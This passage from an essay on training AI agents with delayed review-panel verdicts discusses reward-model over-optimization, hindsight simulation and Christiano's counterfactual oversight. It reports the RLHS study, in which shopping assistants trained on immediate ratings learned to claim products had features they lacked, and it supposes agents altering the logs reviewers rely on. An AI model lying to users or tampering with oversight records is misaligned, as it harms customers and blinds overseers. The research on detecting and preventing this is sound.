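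Rewriting the instructions took few resources but stopped helping after the first refresh, and for research plans it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, provided that the grader learned from the expert's reasoning. A grader trained on the story scores alone failed within 200 steps after every refresh, while one trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. A review panel that records only "objection" or "no objection" therefore discards much of what a grader could learn from the panel's five hours of work.

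A further test by Ye and Benton shows why the new feedback has to be on the trained system's outputs. They used the story grader from each successive refresh to train the original model from scratch. On outputs close to the original model's, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well. But training with the graders from the second and third iterations recovered the full gain, while training with the grader based only on the original model's outputs did not. A company that tests its predictor only on old changes could not detect this difference.

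The evidence is limited because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and because a language model's judgments are simpler than a real expert's.

### What a delay would do to the loop

The study had no label delay, since the expert model graded outputs on request. With a panel that takes 60 days, step 2 would fail first, because engineers would not learn that the panel's scores had begun to fall until two months later. They would have to fix the length of each round in advance, and some rounds would be too long. The number of safe steps varied a lot between runs, so a length that worked last time is only a rough guide.

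The engineers could pause training while they wait for verdicts, but an initial batch and three refreshes, at two months each, would mean eight months of waiting. They could instead keep training, but the verdicts would then describe an earlier version of the agents. If over-optimization takes a few hundred steps and the agents train for thousands in two months, the new verdicts would mostly cover mistakes the agents no longer make. Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse, so the engineers should at least save earlier versions of the agents and be ready to go back to one.

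For the hypothetical company, the number of verdicts is a bigger obstacle than the delay. The smallest fine-tuning schedule for stories began with 3,000 graded outputs and added 1,500 at each refresh. If the panel can review 200 changes a month, the first batch takes 15 months and three refreshes take almost two more years, so the loop suits judgments that take minutes much better than those that take five hours.

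### Ratings before and after the outcome

A company could instead train on judgments that people can give immediately, but the system might learn to influence those judgments. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this risk with simulated shopping assistants. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from. The assistant can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

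A large language model played the customers and compared conversations, and the researchers trained the assistants on its preferences. When the model judged each conversation right after it ended, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. By the end, one assistant had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

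The remedy, called hindsight simulation, changes only when the customer judges the conversation. After the customer decides, a model simulates what happens next, so the customer learns whether the television has 8K resolution before judging the conversation. Training on these judgments gave a lower rating of 0.41 but a utility of +0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tried two of their assistants on 200 people.

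| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to train on fast judgments, because people could not tell the good assistant from the bad one until they knew how their purchase had turned out.

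### Why the simulator must not listen to the system

The argument for hindsight depends on the difference between two averages. *Foresight value* is the average utility over the outcomes a person expects, and *hindsight value* is the average utility over the outcomes a simulator produces. The assistant's words can change either value by influencing the person's choice, but their influence on how the person expects that choice to turn out affects only the foresight value.

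Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest assistant tells the customer, who buys nothing, and the utility is 0. A dishonest assistant praises the cheapest television and leaves the customer 95% sure that it has 8K. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value of the lie is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so immediate feedback rewards lying over honesty.

With a poor simulator that is wrong 30% of the time, whatever the assistant said, the value of the lie is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so honesty is still the better choice. But if the simulator takes the conversation as input and treats the assistant's claim as true, the value of the lie goes back to 0.90. The simulator can be inaccurate, but its errors must not depend on what the assistant told the user.

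Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. Utility fell from +0.18 to +0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This supports the argument, though simulating whether a television has a listed feature is much easier than simulating the effects of a software change.

Independence removes the reward for persuading people of something false, but not the reward for steering them toward choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator predicts 80% of the time that one unsuitable television has 8K, selling it has an expected reward of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and an assistant will learn to sell it. The simulator then becomes another proxy that the assistant can over-optimize. At the company, a simulator that wrongly predicts that tidy backups can be restored would lead to the same broken backups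 as the original predictor.

Hindsight also misses whatever the simulated outcome leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. Customers learned about only the product they bought, so the feedback didn't penalize the omission. This is the selective-labels problem again, and the company would face it if it simulated only the changes its agents proposed.

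### What the remedies cost

Shorter rounds between reviews take more calendar time and more of the panel's time, and each added round helps less. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd ln k to the true gain. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from four to eight. If the company already has verdicts for its first round, two rounds require one 60-day wait, four require three and eight require seven. Going from four rounds to eight thus adds about eight months of waiting, compared with two months for going from one to two.

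Experiments also show that gains shrink over successive rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small language models, using a larger reward model in place of human labelers. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Training the proxy on the verdicts from every round worked best, so old verdicts are worth keeping.

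Wolf and colleagues also compared ways to begin each round. Restarting from the original system was the most reliable, while systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization. Restarting works well with late verdicts because the restarted agents will probably go through the same kinds of change as before, and by then the panel has judged those changes. However, the company discards the agents' previous training each time it restarts.

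A limit on how far the system may move needs no new verdicts while it operates. The cost is improvement that the company gives up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how large the limit should be. In their model, each possible output has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. The expected gain from M comparisons and a KL limit of K is then at most

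σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of outputs relevant to a given request. Beyond the point where the two quantities are equal, a looser limit cannot raise this ceiling and risks over-optimization. The limit should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Leaving p aside, going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 justifies a limit about a third larger and raises the possible gain by about 15%.

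In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and noise-free labels, this square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. By this measure, a company that already has 10,000 verdicts would gain little from 2,000 pending ones. But Aouad and colleagues assume that nobody chooses comparisons based on earlier results, so their formula cannot account for the main value of new verdicts, which is that they cover the system's new behavior.

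KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. Gao and colleagues note that a well-aimed change can alter a system's behavior a great deal while keeping the KL divergence small. In the example with drafts, the best setting shown has a KL divergence of 0.64, and at 1.8 the agents are already worse than when they started. Engineers would need actual verdicts to find the turning point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing KL divergence during training did not improve the trade-off and had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

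Engineers can also reweight old verdicts to match the system's current outputs, as they would after any other shift in the mix of cases. With 64 drafts per change, each old verdict on a broken backup would count 47 times. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applied such weights to a model that summarizes text. Without new labels, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

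The weights probably account for only part of the improvement. Raw weights were so erratic that Ackermann and colleagues flattened them until a ratio of a million to one became about 1.01 to one. In a separate single run, about two-thirds of the improvement came from another change, which limited how far each round could move from the previous round instead of from the original system. Reweighting requires no extra work from the panel, but it cannot help with a kind of change that the panel has never judged.

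Simulated hindsight avoids the wait, but someone has to build the simulator and check it against real outcomes, which still arrive late. The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. If the company values each day's consequences 1% less than the previous day's, a 60-day simulation can miss up to 54% of the value at stake, and a one-year simulation about 2.5%. Where possible, the company should run a real test instead. For example, it can restore a backup on a spare machine the same afternoon, and the result doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks or what the agent wrote about it.

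## Whether to act before the verdict arrives

The company can find out within hours whether a backup restores by testing it on a spare machine. Finding out whether the panel will accept keeping backups for a shorter time takes about 60 days, so the company must either wait or act on a prediction.

In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano argues for acting before the verdict arrives. People usually discuss three ways to run a machine: without supervision, on a person's instructions, or with a person watching who can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the machine does what it predicts a person would have told it to do. It consults a real person only about the few decisions picked by the coin flip described earlier. Because the machine never waits for the real answer, the person can take as long as the question deserves. Christiano suggests that even a whole democracy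 could fill the person's role.

For a review panel, the argument needs four premises:

1. A slow verdict is a better target than a quick check.
2. The predictor tracks the slow verdict at least as well as a quick human check would.
3. The company finds the predictor's errors soon enough.
4. The company can bear the harm that those errors do in the meantime.

### Slow verdicts as a target

Some of the evidence that time and information change people's judgments comes from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers poll a representative group, give its members information and time for discussion, and poll them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon, and participants also know measurably more afterward.

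A shift is not always an improvement, though, and sometimes it is very small. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that, among those who took a side, 57.0% favored resuming at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Individual members may have switched in both directions, but anyone who wanted only the majority's answer could have had it before the session.

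A software review differs from a poll because reviewers spend much of the time finding things out. The reviewers of the backup change, for example, tried to restore lost data and consulted a lawyer. The case for the slow verdict is strong when the review collects new facts, and weaker when reviewers only think longer about the same ones. The company can tell which is happening by recording each reviewer's opinion on the first day and comparing it with the final verdict. If the two nearly always agree for some kind of change, the company should shorten that review instead of predicting its result.

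### Person against model

The predictor only has to do as well as the person who would otherwise approve changes after a quick look, and that person may not do very well. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked researchers to predict the outcomes for pairs of ideas from their own field. They struggled, even though most had published on the topic and they spent 9.1 minutes on each pair.

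Models can come close to a group's average judgment. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate it is to do things like cry on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's own ratings, and three later models' estimates were closer than those of at least 96% of participants. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), the sentences proposed by language models deviated less from the judges' average than the judges' own sentences did.

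The comparison on social norms favors the models, because they tried to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. The ratings were also quick impressions. Christiano proposes a fairer test, in which the context of a decision is recorded and a person and a model both try to predict the result of extended deliberation. If the model predicts it better, Christiano thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker.

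Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, ran something close to this test long before current language models. They collected predictions from a statistical model and 83 legal experts for 68 US Supreme Court cases before oral argument. The model used six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from and who had appealed. The experts, 38 of them former Supreme Court clerks, could consult anything they liked. The model predicted 75.0% of the outcomes correctly and the experts 59.1%, but the experts did slightly better on individual justices' votes (67.9% against 66.7%).

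The experts did much better than the model on narrow procedural questions. In a case about whether an employer could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Such cases probably depended on the wording of a statute, and the six facts the model used did not include that wording. A reviewer at the company might have the same advantage over the predictor if a customer's contract required 90 days of backups and the predictor had never been given it.

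These weak spots also change from one model to the next. Such procedural questions are classed as judicial power cases, which the simple model predicted poorly in 2002. Stiglitz reports that a newer model predicts judicial power cases very well but criminal procedure cases poorly. The company would have to repeat the contest whenever it replaced its predictor.

Suppose a team compares the predictor with a reviewer who has two minutes per change, using 300 randomly chosen changes. On day 0 the team saves everything known about each change. The predictor and the reviewer each give a probability that the panel will object, and the panel then reaches its verdict without seeing either answer. The panel objects to 30 changes. The predictor had warned about 24 of them and the reviewer about 18, with 14 in common, so the predictor alone caught ten and the reviewer alone caught four. If the two were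 equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 18% of the time, so the panel would have spent 1,500 hours without settling which is better.

The company could run a larger test by using old verdicts, provided that the model wasn't trained on them and the reviewer doesn't remember them. It should also add up the harm each forecaster's mistakes would have caused, since a count of missed objections gives a misnamed file the same weight as a lost database. The company need not choose between the predictor and the reviewer, since together they caught 28 of the 30 objections.

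Some companies may want to skip the panel and have language models simulate its deliberations, but until a simulation has predicted real verdicts, its transcript is no evidence of what a panel would decide, however thoughtful it looks. Jang and colleagues tried this with the reactor question. They built 498 agents for each of six models from the survey records of real respondents, and had them read both sides' arguments and debate in groups of six. The real panel favored resuming construction, but with all six models a majority of the agents ended up in favor of halting it. Agents that never saw one another's words ended within 9 percentage points of those that debated, so much of the shift in opinion had little to do with discussion. Yet when asked directly what the real panel had recommended, all six models answered correctly. The agents had only five facts about each respondent and went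 through a much less extensive process than the real panel, so better simulations may be possible.

### How soon errors come to light

One mistaken belief can lead to many bad decisions. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a learner that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. If it misjudges some kind of case, it will make an average of 99 bad decisions before the one that gets corrected. At the 0.001% feedback rate Christiano mentions elsewhere, it would make about 100,000.

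Delay adds to this count. The hypothetical company audits one in nine of the changes its predictor doesn't flag. Suppose that 20 unflagged changes a month share a fault the predictor misses. On average, the lottery first picks the ninth of these. The verdict takes another 60 days, during which the agents make 40 more, for a total of 49. If the panel audited every unflagged change, the total would fall only to 41, and the audits would take nine times as many hours. If the panel kept the same lottery but reached its verdicts in 30 days, the total would fall to 29.

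A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't determine when they happen. They could all happen in the week when the company moves its customers' data. Christiano considers three responses: replace supervised learning, understand it far better, or build systems that can survive a few failures at the worst possible time. He thinks the last is by far the least demanding.

If agents drop every proposal the panel seems likely to reject, the company may never learn that they were too cautious, because the panel won't see the proposals it would have approved. Stiglitz sees a similar danger for courts. As predictions improve, parties will settle the cases they would lose under current law, including those in which a court might have changed that law. The company can avoid missing its agents' errors by sending the panel a small random sample of the dropped proposals, which reviewers can judge without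 anyone carrying them out.

### Which errors the company can bear

Christiano describes the favorable situation in *Low stakes alignment*. Stakes are low if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. More formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. Over T decisions, the goal is to do worse than a well-behaved system by no more than an amount of order

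ρ · k · √T.

If a wrong change costs at most $5,000 and k is 2,000, then the company could lose at most ρk, or $10 million, before the first verdict arrives. Leaving out constant factors, the whole expression comes to $1.55 billion for two years' 24,000 changes. Getting all of them wrong would cost only $120 million, so this guarantee is worthless to the company for now. The tighter bounds for delayed feedback, of order ρ√(kT), still allow a loss of about $35 million.

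Some acts are high-stakes even though they do no immediate damage. If an agent alters the logs that the panel relies on, every later error becomes harder to find. Small acts can also add up. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that AI could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand the steps.

These objections aren't decisive, because the company doesn't have to treat all changes alike. A mistake about a button's color does far less harm than a mistake about the only copy of a database. If engineers can estimate even roughly how much harm each mistake would do, they can decide case by case.

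### A threshold for acting

Let p be the predicted chance that the panel will object, L the loss from a wrong act, and w the cost of waiting for the verdict from now on. Acting now has an expected cost of pL. Waiting costs w. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL < w, or

p < w/L.

Suppose that the shorter backup period would save $100 a month in storage, so a 60-day wait costs $200.

| Loss from a wrong act | Act now if the chance of an objection is below |
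|---|---|
| $1,000 (engineers can mostly undo the act) | 20% |
| $5,000 | 4% |
| $50,000 | 0.4% |

The predictor gave the backup change an 8% chance of an objection. The company should go ahead before the verdict only if engineers can mostly undo the change. The panel eventually objected, so going ahead would have cost $1,000, but the company could avoid all such mistakes only by waiting for every verdict.

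The rule favors acting slightly too much. Delaying a change that the panel will reject costs the company nothing, so the true expected cost of waiting is (1 − p)w, which lowers the threshold to w/(w + L). The thresholds for the three rows become 16.7%, 3.8% and 0.4%, and the correction matters only when L is small.

Only the future cost of waiting counts. If a review is certain to end on day 60, then by day 30 half the cost of waiting is spent and $100 remains, so the threshold for a $5,000 loss drops from 4% to 2%. The predicted chance of an objection also changes as a case ages, so engineers should recalculate both that chance and the threshold.

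### What the threshold leaves out

The rule applies to one change at a time, but errors come in groups. Suppose the predictor misjudges one kind of change, which makes up 2% of the agents' changes. Of the 2,000 changes made before the first verdict, 40 will be wrong, costing $200,000 at $5,000 each. With immediate verdicts, the company might have stopped after the first wrong change.

This risk can be missed even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose each of 2,000 changes has a 2% chance of an objection. If the changes are independent, the company can expect 40 wrong acts and will very likely get between 28 and 52. If they all raise the same question and so get the same verdict, there is a 98% chance of no wrong acts and a 2% chance of 2,000. The average number of wrong acts and w/L are the same in both cases, but the second puts $10 million at risk.

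Adding a second AI model as a check may do little to reduce blind spots. Strimling and colleagues found that when one model over- or underrated a behavior, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. All four models rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low on a ten-point scale, perhaps because they missed that mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that 20.9% of criticisms overlapped between AI reviewers, compared with 3.4% between human reviewers. This doesn't prove that AI reviewers also miss the same problems, but it gives the company little reason to count two models as independent checks.

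Calibration may also be out of date. If the predictor gives a group of changes a 2.5% chance of an objection and the true rate has risen to 5%, the company will act on the whole group when it should hold them. An engineer who suspects that the true rate could be double the stated one should halve the threshold.

Low thresholds are hard to check even when nothing has changed. Audits have the same difficulty here as with rare disasters, because it would take about 750 approvals in a row, or seven and a half months of audits, to show that an objection rate is below 0.4%. Among the software-fault predictors described earlier, the smallest typical calibration error was 2 percentage points, five times the 0.4% threshold.

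The last omission concerns acts that nobody can undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a natural area, when better information may arrive later. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone indifferent to risk. Suppose a change is worth $2,400 if the panel approves it and costs $5,000 if not, with an 8% chance of an objection. The expected value of acting now is

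0.92 × $2,400 − 0.08 × $5,000 = $1,808.

That is better than never acting. But if the company waits and acts only with approval, it gets 0.92 × ($2,400 − $200), or $2,024.

The w/L rule already includes this benefit, because it compares acting with waiting for the verdict, but it leaves out anything else the company might learn by waiting. Suppose a change has a 3% chance of an objection and a possible loss of $5,000. The expected loss is $150, less than the $200 cost of waiting until day 60, so the rule favors acting. But suppose the panel will also decide an almost identical case in ten days. Waiting until then costs only $33 and removes nearly all of the $150 expected loss if the same reasoning settles both cases. The rule leaves out this option because it covers only two dates, today and day 60.

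Irreversible acts also remain risky after the panel approves them. If the panel changes its standards next year, the company can return to a longer backup period but can't recover the backups it has already deleted. L should include some allowance for this risk.

### Judging an act after its outcome

So far we have assumed that the verdict is the same whether or not the company acts first. In practice, acting first can affect the verdict, because a panel that reviews a completed act usually knows how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the outcome was bad. Reviewers may also judge a completed change more leniently because undoing it would be expensive.

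Acting before the verdict arrives can lead the predictor to underestimate the chance of an objection. Suppose agents propose 100 changes, each with a 10% chance of losing data, and the panel would reject all of them beforehand. If the company makes the changes first and the panel judges them by their results, it objects only to the ones that lose data, which is about ten. A predictor trained on those verdicts will estimate a 10% chance of an objection to similar changes. That is below the 20% threshold for changes that engineers can mostly undo, so the agents may go on making them.

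*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends hiding the predictor's number from reviewers. This doesn't fully hide the prediction once the system acts on it, because reviewers who find a change already live can infer that the predictor rated it safe.

Outcomes can also reveal facts that the panel should use, such as when a failed restore shows that the backup code was broken all along. It is difficult to separate such discoveries from luck, but one way is to ask reviewers for two verdicts. They first judge the record as it stood on day 0, without learning whether the change went ahead. They then see what happened and may revise their judgment, giving reasons. The company can train on the first verdict and add any newly discovered fact to the description of future cases.

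The company could instead hold back some low-risk changes at random and compare their verdicts with those on live changes, but this would be slow. If the panel objected to 5% of the held changes and 3% of the live ones, the company would need about 1,500 reviews of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Asking for two verdicts on the same change requires far fewer cases, because each change serves as its own comparison.

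### Five policies compared

In the 60 days before the first verdict, the company's agents propose 2,000 changes. The predictor gives 400 of them a 40% chance of an objection, and these should wait even if engineers could mostly undo them. The other 1,600 look routine and have a 2.5% chance each, for an expected 40 objections. Waiting costs $200 per change and a wrong act costs $5,000. The company could handle the routine changes in five ways:

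- It waits for every verdict.
- It acts on all 1,600.
- It acts on all of them but spends $40 per change to keep the old state available, so a wrong act costs $1,000.
- It allows at most 400 unreviewed acts, and the other 1,200 changes wait.
- It pays $3 for a two-minute human check of each change and holds any that worry the reviewer. Reviewers hold 160 changes, including half of the 40 objectionable ones.

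The table gives the total cost in three situations. In the second, the predictor and the quick reviewers share the blind spot described above, so there are 40 more objections that neither predicts.

| Policy | Predictor calibrated | Blind spot of 40 changes | Every act wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Act | $200,000 | $400,000 | $8.0 million |
| Act reversibly | $104,000 | $144,000 | $1.7 million |
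| Cap unreviewed acts at 400 | $290,000 | $340,000 | $2.2 million |
| Quick human check | $137,000 | $337,000 | $7.2 million |

Acting on everything works better than waiting if the predictor is calibrated, but worse if it has a blind spot. The company can't tell which is true until the verdicts arrive.

Acting reversibly is cheapest in both of those situations, but the $1,000 figure needs testing. Engineers should practice undoing a few changes, preferably several weeks after making them, when other code may have come to depend on them. Even if they undo a change, they can't recall data that has already reached a customer.

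The cap looks unattractive in the first two columns, but the last column shows why it is useful. It limits the damage from errors nobody has anticipated, so the company should base it on the loss it could survive, not on the predictor's estimates. A separate limit for each kind of change would help more, since it would stop one new agent habit from using up the whole allowance. When verdicts take 60 days, a cap of 400 changes awaiting verdicts lets about 200 unreviewed changes through each month.

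The value of the human check depends on whether people notice what the predictor misses. If the reviewers had spotted all 40 blind-spot changes, the middle figure would fall from $337,000 to about $145,000. People may notice some of these problems, since *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that only 5.1% of criticisms overlapped between a human and an AI reviewer. But a reviewer won't discover in a two-minute look that a backup fails to restore.

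Combining policies doesn't always help. Of the 160 changes that the quick reviewers hold, 20 (12.5%) are objectionable. That is well above the 4% threshold for changes that engineers can't undo, so holding those makes sense. If a change is reversible, waiting costs $200, while going ahead costs $165 ($40 plus 12.5% of $1,000). The company should therefore reserve its human checks for changes it can't undo.

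If a wrong action cost $50,000 and nobody could undo it, the routine changes would no longer qualify for action before the verdict. Their 2.5% risk is six times the threshold, and acting on all 1,600 would cost an expected $2 million, compared with $320,000 for waiting. The company should wait for those verdicts and move the changes that are most expensive to delay to the front of the panel's queue.
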